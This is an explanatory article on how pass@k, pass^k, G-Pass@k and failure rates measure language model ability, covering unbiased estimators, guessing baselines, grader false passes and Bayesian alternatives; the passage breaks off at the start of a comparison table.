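# Pass@k, failure rates and what they show about language model ability

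## What it means to say that a model can do something

Language models choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Suppose a researcher gives a model the same mathematics problem 100 times, starting afresh each time, and 5 of the answers are right. One colleague concludes that the model can solve the problem, since it has done so five times. Another concludes that it can't, since anyone relying on it would have gone wrong 95 times out of 100. They disagree only about what "can" means, and that affects whether a researcher reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or the failure rate, the share of attempts that fail.

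### Where the 5 right answers come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Two philosophers, Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of such a model as a function that takes in a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. Randomness enters only afterwards. A formula called the softmax turns the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

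$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the list and runs the function again. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete. One complete answer is called an attempt, or sample. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, an unlucky early draw can make the whole answer wrong.

The temperature $T$ controls how much the draw favours high scores. If two candidate tokens have scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token comes up about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the program always takes the top-scoring token, which in principle makes every attempt identical, but in practice attempts often differ. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o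 and GPT-4o mini each question on a hard science test 100 times at temperature 0, and found that the same model still gave inconsistent answers under identical conditions.

Testing at temperature 0 can also understate a model's ability. A commenter in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that if the top-scoring path leads to a wrong answer, the model will return that answer every time, even if sampling at a higher temperature and ranking the outputs would almost always give the right one. So 100 failures at temperature 0 may be little more evidence of inability than one failure.

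The prompt is the text that the model receives, and the same question can be put in many different prompts. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a tester can ask for the sum of 23 and 34 with "What is 23 + 34?" or with other wordings, and the wording can change the result a good deal. They count the prompt, the temperature and the method of drawing tokens as background conditions of a test, much as the lighting is when an expert inspects a vase.

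Finally, a grader decides whether an answer is right. The grader can be an answer key, a set of unit tests for code, a proof checker, a person or another model. Graders can make mistakes. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two versions, when the update had only changed how the model formatted its code and the grading rule didn't handle the new format. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and trouble extracting the answer as possible causes of a single failed item, so it treats the failure as an observation and not yet a diagnosis.

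The success probability, $p$, is the chance that one attempt will pass when the model, question, prompt, settings and grader are all fixed. The 5 right answers in 100 attempts give an estimate of 5% for $p$, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%. Changing the prompt or the temperature may change $p$, so a success probability always describes a model under stated conditions.

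### Existence, reliability and latent ability

The colleague impressed by the five successes is making an existence claim, that the model can do this under at least some conditions. The other colleague is denying a reliability claim, that the model does this nearly every time someone asks. Both colleagues can be right, and if we set luck aside for now, they probably are when $p = 0.05$.

A single genuine success establishes the existence claim, however many other attempts fail. It gives little support to the reliability claim, which a handful of failures is enough to refute. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, therefore suits the existence claim, while pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, suits the reliability claim.

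*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on $p$, the success probability of each question, to decide when a model "can" answer it. Below a tiny value $\epsilon$, a right answer is effectively impossible for the model. Above a value $\delta$, the model counts as having a stable capability rather than making lucky guesses. Between the two, results vary a lot from attempt to attempt, and a question with $p = 0.05$ would normally fall there. But the definition allows $\delta$ to be anything from just above 0 up to 1, so the verdict depends on a number that the researcher picks. Meincke and colleagues show how much this choice can matter by scoring the same GPT-4o answers against different thresholds. The model did best when a question counted as passed with 51% of the attempts right. When all 100 had to be right, it barely beat random guessing in most test conditions.

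Someone can also claim that a model has a latent ability, meaning one that it does not show under the prompt and settings used. If the tally had been 0 out of 100, the attempts would support neither an existence claim nor a reliability claim, yet someone might still maintain that the model is able to solve the problem and that something in the test got in the way. They would need evidence from outside the 100 attempts. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) treats a capability as latent if prompting, or steering the model's internal activity, brings it out, and as absent if it requires training. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, offers a way to look for the obstacle. It measures performance on a task as it stands, then again after supplying the correct results of the earlier steps that the task depends on. If a model fails the plain version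 and passes the assisted one, the problem was in the earlier steps.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguished between what people can do and what they actually do long before language models existed. Noam Chomsky held that people produce and understand sentences by following unconscious grammatical rules, and in 1965 he separated a speaker's competence, the underlying knowledge of the language, from performance, what the speaker actually says. The two often differ. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows how to conjugate "swim", and the slip shows only that other limits, such as attention and memory, also affect speech.

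In Firestone's more striking example, infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists gave them a test that didn't require motor control, showing them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as though surprised. They knew something about gravity that their natural behaviour didn't show.

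*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without relying on "knowledge" in Chomsky's sense, which is something people have, so that both terms can apply to language models. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Under these definitions, a system can succeed without competence or fail despite having it, just as a student might pass an exam by cheating or prepare well and fail because they panic.

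Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models almost always worry about models that succeed without competence, like a student who cheats, and hardly ever about models that fail despite having it, like a student who panics. The first worry is well founded. Harding and Sharadin describe how BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using crude shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. But models also fail despite competence. In one experiment that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, researchers asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned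 to the two sentences, without asking the question. This comparison often gave better results. A model could assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability and still do badly when asked for an explicit judgement, which is a separate skill.

They suspect the one-sidedness comes from a reasonable wish not to see human qualities where there are none. That seems plausible, but it leads to an uneven standard. People count a success in the model's favor only after ruling out other explanations, while they count a failure against it straight away.

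### Gwern's maxim

The best-known protest against this habit came from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and early user of OpenAI's GPT-3. On 17 July 2020, Gwern reminded other users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern wrote this from experience, having eventually found a prompt and settings that worked in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, and concluded that "the failure was mine".

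The second half of the maxim holds as a matter of logic, because nobody can try every prompt and setting, and an untried one might work. Sampling can still put an upper bound on $p$ under fixed conditions. If $p$ were above 3%, 100 independent samples would all fail less than 5% of the time. This bound applies to the prompt and temperature tested, and extending it to other prompts requires further argument.

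The first half of the maxim needs more care, because a success can be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random, each with equal probability. It has some chance of giving the correct answer to any question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{47}$ attempts. If one success were proof of knowledge, UNIFORM would know everything that fits into its output, and "knows" would no longer distinguish one model from another.

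Luck can also produce right answers on ordinary tests. If the problem in the opening example had been multiple choice with four options, blind guessing would have produced about 25 right answers in 100, so 5 would be worse than guessing. If the answer had been a whole number between 1 and 1,000, a blind guesser would be right about once in 1,000 attempts, and chance would be very unlikely to produce 5 successes in 100. A model can also be right by accident without guessing blindly. Harding and Sharadin describe a user who tells a model to output a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. Sometimes the model will output 57, which is correct but is no evidence that it can add. They suggest varying the input. A model that is adding should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, and keep it when "+" becomes "plus".

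Stretching the maxim creates a different problem. The blog post *GPT-3*, about the effect of prompts on the model's fiction, says that if GPT-3 fails at a task, this proves only that the prompt didn't work. Taken as a general rule, that makes every claim of ability unfalsifiable, because a defender can blame any failure on the prompt.

Psychologists faced the same problem and dealt with it by removing the suspected obstacles one by one to see whether the failure persisted. Firestone's example is a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised Nim in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Some undiscovered teaching method might have worked, but since his vocal tract could no longer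 explain the failure, a lack of competence had become the better explanation.

Firestone describes a comparable case in machines, in which researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. They had only two answers to choose from, as people did, and the researchers had ruled out limits like those of eyesight as an explanation. Failures of this kind are evidence that a model lacks an ability, but not proof.

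### Knowledge as getting it right across variations

Many researchers would go further and say that occasional successes don't amount to knowledge at all. Nobody would say that a child knows 7 × 8 if the child gets it right five times in 100. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call the argument behind this the robustness strategy. They illustrate it with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on everyone else's, which leads the tutor to suspect that the student cheated or memorised the questions. Similarly, a model that had a capability should succeed on every sort of task for which that capability is enough, so failing on one of them makes the capability a worse explanation of the model's successes.

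*The Master Key Hypothesis* includes a similar requirement in its definition of a capability, which must hold up under minor rewording of the question and the prompt. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues for such tests in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture. Her main example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading the questioner's face, since the horse failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight.

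Grzankowski and colleagues accept the form of the argument but object to how quickly people apply it. It is an inference to the best explanation, so it doesn't work if something else explains the model's failure equally well. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", perhaps because they receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. That would be more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. People also make predictable errors. They often judge that two things together are more likely than one of them alone, but psychologists don't conclude that people can't reason about probability.

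Much therefore depends on what counts as an ordinary variation. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", then repeated them with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The researchers who had first reported the ability replied that solvers have to count positions in a shuffled alphabet, which language models did badly without tools, so the new puzzles tested counting as well as analogy. Millière and Rathkopf note that people have to keep track of positions too, but can look back at the shuffled alphabet as they go, which makes the extra task easier for them. This reply doesn't apply to a reworded question that adds no new demand. If a model solves a sum written with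 "+" but fails the same sum written with "plus", the failure is much harder to blame on some other skill.

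## How pass@k is computed, and when a success is luck

Pass@k comes from research on writing programs automatically, where failed attempts matter little because a computer can run the tests. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, into C++. A translation model proposed up to 100 versions of each line. A search procedure then combined them into whole programs, starting with the most probable, until one compiled and passed a few public tests. Their main measure was the "success rate at B", the share of problems solved within B trials. The system solved about 25% of problems using only the top translation of each line, and 44.7% with 100 trials.

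In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted the idea and gave pass@k its present form. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model further trained on public code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A problem counted as solved if any of the k programs Codex wrote for it passed all the tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

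If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass@k is the average of this over the $M$ questions in a test:

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on a single attempt. With 10 attempts, Codex would almost certainly solve the easiest, and would have an 84% chance of solving the middle one and a 5% chance of solving the hardest. With 100 attempts, its chance of solving the hardest would rise to 39%. A model that gets a problem right 5 times in 100 has a 40% chance of solving it within 10 attempts.

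Pass@k should be computed for each problem first, then averaged across problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, pass@10 would be about 96%. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and extra attempts on the others can't make up for those.

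Pass@k also depends on the temperature. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when k is large because only one attempt has to be right. For one mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Two pass@k figures are hard to compare if one researcher tuned the temperature for each k and the other didn't.

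### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Nobody knows $p$, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from attempts. The obvious way is to make k attempts at each question and record whether any succeeded. But that yields a single yes or no per question, and the total can jump about from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made $n=200$ attempts at each problem, counted the number $c$ that passed, and worked out how often $k$ attempts picked at random from the 200 would include a success:

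$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts out of $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick only failures. Suppose a model succeeds on 2 of 10 attempts. There are 252 ways to pick 5 attempts, and 56 of them use only the 8 failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is $1-56/252=0.778$.

Chen and colleagues show that putting $c/n=0.2$ into the definition instead, which gives $1-0.8^5=0.672$, produces a biased estimate. The estimate is too low on average because this method amounts to picking 5 attempts from the 10 with replacement, so the same attempt can come up twice. Five such picks cover only about 4.1 different attempts on average, which leaves fewer chances of finding a success.

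Suppose $p$ is exactly 0.2, so the true pass@5 is 0.672. A researcher who makes 10 attempts will sometimes see 2 successes and sometimes more or fewer. Chen's formula gives 0.778 for 2 successes, which is too high, and 0.5 for 1 success and 0 for none, which are too low. Its average over all possible counts, weighted by probability, is exactly 0.672. The shortcut gives the right value for 2 successes but only 0.41 for 1, and its average is 0.594, which is too low. Chen's formula is unbiased because it averages over every set of 5 attempts from the 10, and each set is a fair trial of pass@5.

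The difference shrinks as $n$ grows. For 5 successes in 100 attempts, the two estimates of pass@10 are 0.416 and 0.401. The formula only works when $n$ is at least $k$, so forecasting pass@k for $k$ larger than the number of attempts requires further assumptions.

### Pass@k, best-of-N and majority voting

Someone who asks a model the same question 100 times still has to choose one of the 100 answers, so a pass@100 of 70% doesn't mean they will end up with the right answer 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already has access to the unit tests choose the best of k samples. In best-of-N selection, a selector without access to the correct answer, such as a reward model trained to score answers, chooses from N attempts. Majority voting, which *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper on "self-consistency", selects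 the most common final answer.

A poor method of selecting among attempts can lose most of the gain from making repeated attempts. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem and unit tests used to select among them, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead selected the attempt to which the model had given the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Kulal's original measure was closer to best-of-N than to today's pass@k, because the system used the public tests to select one program, which then also had to pass hidden tests.

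Majority voting stalls for a different reason, which is that a model's most common answer can be wrong. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. The accuracy of majority voting therefore tends towards the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. Iyengar reports that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, this accuracy levelled off near 43%, while pass@k climbed to 98%. Asking other models to judge the answers has limits too, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers in one set of MATH problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

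None of this matters much for a claim that the model has an ability, since that needs only one genuine success, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to use the model.

### What happens at very large k

As $k$ grows, $(1-p)^k$ shrinks towards zero on every question where $p is even slightly above zero, and stays at 1 where $p$ is zero. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Pass@k* that pass@k therefore tends to the share of questions with $p$ above zero.

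That share is not very informative. The softmax gives every token some probability, so if a model samples from its whole vocabulary, its pass@k tends to 100% as k grows on any question whose answer fits into its output. The same is true of UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's random picker of tokens. Researchers can avoid this by excluding unlikely tokens. Chen and colleagues, for instance, sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. But then the limit depends partly on the cut-off they chose.

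UNIFORM would need an absurd number of attempts, but a model that guesses in the right format needs far fewer. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers. With 8,192 attempts per problem, its pass@k reached 100%. They attribute this to the small number of possible answers. To show how reliable the successes are, they propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems on which $p$ is at least τ.

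A guessing baseline makes the problem precise. If a question has $m$ possible answers and a guesser picks one at random each time, each guess succeeds with probability $1/m$, and the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^k$$

The AIME is an American mathematics contest often used to test language models. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so $m$ is 1,000. At $k=1{,}024$, blind guessing would pass $1-0.999^{1024}$, or 64%, of the questions. The table gives this baseline for three answer formats.

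| Possible answers | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 25% | 90% | 99.99% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 24% | 66% | 98.7% | about 100% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12% | 64% |

A pass@1,024 of 70% on the AIME would thus be only slightly better than blind guessing, whereas a pass@8 of 70% would be far better. Even a score well above the baseline can depend heavily on guessing, because models don't have to guess blindly. If a model works out enough of a problem to narrow the answer down to 100 candidates and then guesses, it has a 72% chance of passing within 128 attempts. That partial work may count as an ability, but it isn't the ability to solve the problem.

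Researchers have responded by restricting either the questions or k. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of a training method, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison because a model can raise its score on them just by guessing many times. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, stop at k = 32, which they consider large enough to capture how widely a model explores. But how large k can be before guessing inflates the score depends on the answer format. One of their tests, GPQA-Diamond, usually offers four options per question, so 32 blind guesses at each question would pass nearly all of it.

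Counting the successes is better than only checking whether there were any. In 1,024 attempts at an AIME question, a blind guesser averages about one success and has only about a 0.4% chance of 5 or more, yet pass@k at $k=1{,}024$ gives the question the same score whether it has one success or 5.

### Graders that accept wrong answers

A success can also be a grading error. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but the grader accepts each wrong answer with probability $f$. The chance of at least one false pass in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-f)^k$, the same formula as for guessing. Even a grader that accepts only one in 1,000 wrong answers has a 63% chance of accepting at least one over 1,000 attempts.

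More attempts don't make the accepted answers any more trustworthy. If the grader accepts right answers with probability $r$, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

Iyengar shows that if someone makes many attempts at a question and picks at random from those the grader accepts, the chance of ending up with a right answer approaches this value but can't exceed it. With $r=1$ and $f=0.1\%$, the ceiling is 98% for a question on which $p=5\%$, but only 50% for one on which $p=0.1\%$. Grader errors therefore matter most on the questions where success is rarest, which are the ones that only a large k can add to the score.

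With unit tests, the same program normally gets the same verdict every time, so the randomness comes mostly from the programs the model writes. $f$ therefore depends on the model as well as on the tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this by having models of varying strength write programs for HumanEval and for MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks, usually with 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They then ran the programs that passed the original unit tests against much larger test suites, whose verdicts they treated as correct. One program, for a task that asked for the positive numbers in a list, wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers.

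The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. Some models' accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could have brought those models level with it. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, which suggests that better tests would remove much of it.

Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best limit on the number of attempts. They gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the original tests. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was 5 attempts or fewer for all four models, even with no penalty for making an attempt. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts because the models solved the easy tasks early. The tasks they first passed later were mostly hard ones,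 where a pass is more likely to be false. The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce an answer that an automatic checker accepted, then asked human experts to check a sample of the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% of answers that took 2 attempts, 35% of those that took 3 or 4, and 49% of those that took 5 to 8. The researchers' main concern is lucky guesses, in which the final answer is right but the reasoning is broken. Two language models doing the same check showed the same upward trend, but rejected at most about half as many answers. If the human figures are typical, a researcher can't assume that late successes are genuine, even when k is below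 10.

Larger software tasks have similar problems. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real issues from software projects by writing changes to the code, called patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the issues and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 19.78% of them. In one case, 25 patches had passed without converting a password to text, because the original test only tried passwords that were already text. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

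Other audits have found lower rates. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one that found an average of 7.8% of test-passing patches were wrong across three systems, and another that found 12.75% of one system's patches were wrong but passed the tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked 216 fixes that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and rejected only 4.

Most of these figures are shares of accepted answers, and the chance that a grader accepts a wrong answer can be much higher. By Yu and colleagues' count, the top system on SWE-Bench Verified got 37.8% of the issues wrong, and the original tests accepted its wrong patches for 16.6% of all issues. The tests therefore accepted about 44% of its wrong patches. But $f$ varies between issues, so it would be a mistake to use 44% for all of them. It may be close to zero where the tests are thorough. Where they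 have a gap like the one for passwords, most wrong attempts may pass, and with repeated attempts one will.

The main exception is proof checkers, which check every step of a formal proof. A proof that passes is correct, which is why Stroebl and colleagues class these programs as oracles. A checker may fail to accept a valid proof, for example by running out of time, but that only means more attempts are needed. Guessing a whole proof is also far harder than guessing a number below 1,000. As long as the formal statement matches what the researcher meant, a proof found on the ten-thousandth attempt supports an existence claim as well as one found on the first.

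### The statistical case against pass@k

Even with a perfect grader and no guessing, pass@k may be a poor way to compare models. In *Don't Pass@k*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue that the metric produces unstable rankings and that researchers should replace it.

Hariri and colleagues began with a simulation in which they knew the right ranking. Eleven sets of 30 biased coins represented eleven models answering 30 questions, with average success probabilities from 23% to 73%. They simulated up to 80 attempts per question, ranked the sets by several measures after each round, and compared the results with the true order. Ranking by average accuracy, which estimates pass@1, came close to the true order in the fewest attempts. Rankings by pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 also came close, but needed more attempts.

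They then ran real models 80 times on each question of four mathematics contests, and measured how many attempts it took for a ranking of eleven models to match the final ranking and stay there. On the HMMT contest, ranking by average accuracy took about 44 attempts, and ranking by the best version of pass@k took about 70. On BrUMO, the figures were 27 and 49. On the 2025 AIME, even the ranking by average accuracy didn't reliably settle within 80 attempts.

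Their alternative is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the researcher believes about $p$ before seeing any attempts, and updates it to a posterior. With a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a question with $c$ successes in $n$ attempts gets a posterior mean of

$$\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

With a uniform prior, five successes in 100 attempts give an estimated success rate of 5.9%. Averaging these estimates over the questions gives the model's score, with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%, given the prior and the data. Hariri and colleagues prove that with a uniform prior, this score always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. The practical gain is the interval, and a simple rule that nobody should call one model better than another when their intervals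 overlap.

Under that rule, many leaderboards would have fewer distinct ranks. Two of the simulated models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 attempts per question, the ranking put them in the right order 84% of the time, and reaching about 95% took 199 attempts. When Hariri and colleagues applied their intervals to 20 real models on the 2025 AIME, the models fell into 11 distinct ranks.

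This is good evidence that pass@k is a wasteful way to find out which model has the highest average success probability. It is weaker evidence that pass@k is bad at measuring what it is meant to measure, because every experiment used average accuracy as the reference ranking. Hariri and colleagues were in effect testing how quickly pass@k agrees with pass@1, and sometimes the two should disagree. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each question, while another always solves 12% of the questions and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher pass@1, but its pass@10 is still 12%, while the first model's is 65%. With more attempts, average accuracy would only become more certain to rank the second model first, which is the wrong order for someone who wants to know how many of the questions each model can ever solve. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, defends pass@k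 on similar grounds. He argues against using it as a training target but would keep it as a diagnostic, because a low pass@1 with a high pass@k shows that a model can produce correct answers to which it assigns low probability.

Existence claims are a further difficulty for the Bayesian method because they concern particular questions, not the ranking of models. A model that fails a question 80 times out of 80 gets a posterior mean of 1/82, or about 1.2%. The mean is above zero only because the uniform prior assigns no probability to $p$ being exactly zero. The failures still put an upper bound on $p$ of 3.6% with 95% probability. But if the model succeeds on the 81st attempt, the posterior mean only doubles to about 2.4%, whether the model solved the problem, guessed the answer or got a wrong answer past the grader. Someone has to read the successful attempt to tell which happened.

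## Metrics of repeated success and of failure

The attempts used to estimate pass@k also give the model's failure rate, which is the share of attempts that fail. This rate always equals one minus pass@1, so a model with a pass@1 of 5% has a failure rate of 95%. Because the two figures carry the same information, a failure rate can conflict with pass@k only when k is above 1. The sharpest conflict is between pass@k and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a question succeed.

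### When every attempt has to succeed

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by calling tools. Their agents serve the customers of a shop or an airline, with another language model playing the customer. A company can't let such an agent try a refund ten times and keep the best result, so the researchers wanted a measure of consistency. If attempts are independent, all $k$ of them succeed with probability $p^k$, and averaging over $M$ questions gives

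$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i^k$$

In every attempt at a given τ-bench task, the customer has the same instructions and the database works the same way. Only the sampled messages differ, so pass^k shows how reliably the agent handles different versions of the same conversation.

To estimate pass^k from $n$ attempts with $c$ successes, Yao and colleagues work out what share of all groups of $k$ attempts contain only successes:

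$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This formula, the counterpart of Chen's for pass@k, can give surprising estimates. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for testing agents on simulated users with different personalities, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. There are 45 ways to pick 8 of the 10 trials, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The estimate of pass@8 is 100%, because every group of 8 includes at least one success. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 2.2% as the chance that 8 users in a row all have a good experience. Yet an agent with a success probability of exactly 0.8 would succeed 8 times in a row with probability $0.8^8$, or 16.8%.

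The two figures differ because the estimator is only right on average. Suppose $p$ is 0.8 and a researcher keeps repeating the ten-trial experiment. The estimate is 100% when all ten trials succeed (about 11% of experiments), 20% with 9 successes (about 27%), 2.2% with 8 (about 30%) and zero with fewer (about 32%). The average of these estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 16.8%, although no single experiment can produce that number. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power instead gives an average of 28.7% over many experiments, which is much too high, even though its result for 8 successes looks more sensible.

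Ten trials are too few to estimate pass^8 precisely on one task. With 8 successes in 10, a standard 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from about 49% to 94%, so the interval for $p^8$ runs from about 0.3% to 63%. Adding trials narrows this range only slowly. In one experiment, Agarwal and colleagues ran each combination of task and simulated personality 16 times. On a task about refund eligibility, pass^1 ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 between personalities, while pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. These values correspond to 14 and 15 successes in 16, so one extra failure accounts for the whole difference. Averaging over many tasks cancels much of this noise, so pass^k makes more sense as a score for a whole test than for one task.

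### Thresholds between one success and all

Between one success and k successes there is plenty of room. In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, Junnan Liu, Hongwei Liu and colleagues (2024) fill it with G-Pass@k, the chance that at least a share $\tau$ of $k$ attempts succeed:

$$\text{G-Pass@}k_\tau=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\;\sum_{j=\lceil\tau k\rceil}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p_i^{\,j}(1-p_i)^{k-j}$$

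The inner sum adds the probabilities of every acceptable number of successes. When $\tau$ is just above zero, one success is enough and the formula gives pass@k. When $\tau$ is 1, it gives pass^k.

Raising $\tau$ can reverse a ranking. On one hard test with $k=16$, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 33.3% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 13.6% when one success was enough. When half the attempts had to succeed, the scores were 11.5% and 6.7%. When three quarters had to succeed, Qwen fell to 0.2% and Llama scored 6.6%. The models' scores at temperature 0 on this test are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests it had only 15 questions. Llama's lead at the highest threshold may therefore come from a single question it nearly always solved.

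Cover@τ is the share of questions on which $p$ is at least $\tau$, so it does not depend on $k$. As $k$ grows, the share of attempts that succeed on a question approaches $p$, so G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ, except on questions where $p$ equals $\tau$ exactly. Dragoi and colleagues point out that requiring a majority of attempts to be correct amounts to Cover@0.5. Voting for the most common answer has no fixed threshold, because a right answer with 30% of the votes wins only if each wrong answer gets fewer.

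### When the metrics can disagree

If two models answer the same question with the same prompt, settings and grader, the one with the higher $p$ also has the higher pass@k, pass^k and G-Pass@k and the lower failure rate, because $1-(1-p)^k$, $p^k$ and the chance of reaching any given number of successes all increase with $p$. Its Cover@τ may equal the other model's, if both are above the threshold or both below it, but it can't be lower. These metrics therefore can't rank two models in opposite orders on a single question.

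Pass@k and pass^k can make the same difference between two models look large or small, even when they rank the models in the same order. A model with $p=0.01$ has a pass@100 of 63%, and one with $p=0.05$ has a pass@100 of 99.4%, but both have a pass^100 of practically zero. The choice of metric therefore determines which improvements show up in the score.

With more than one question, the ranking of models can also change. Dragoi and colleagues compare two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each question, while Model B always solves half the questions and never solves the rest.

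| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
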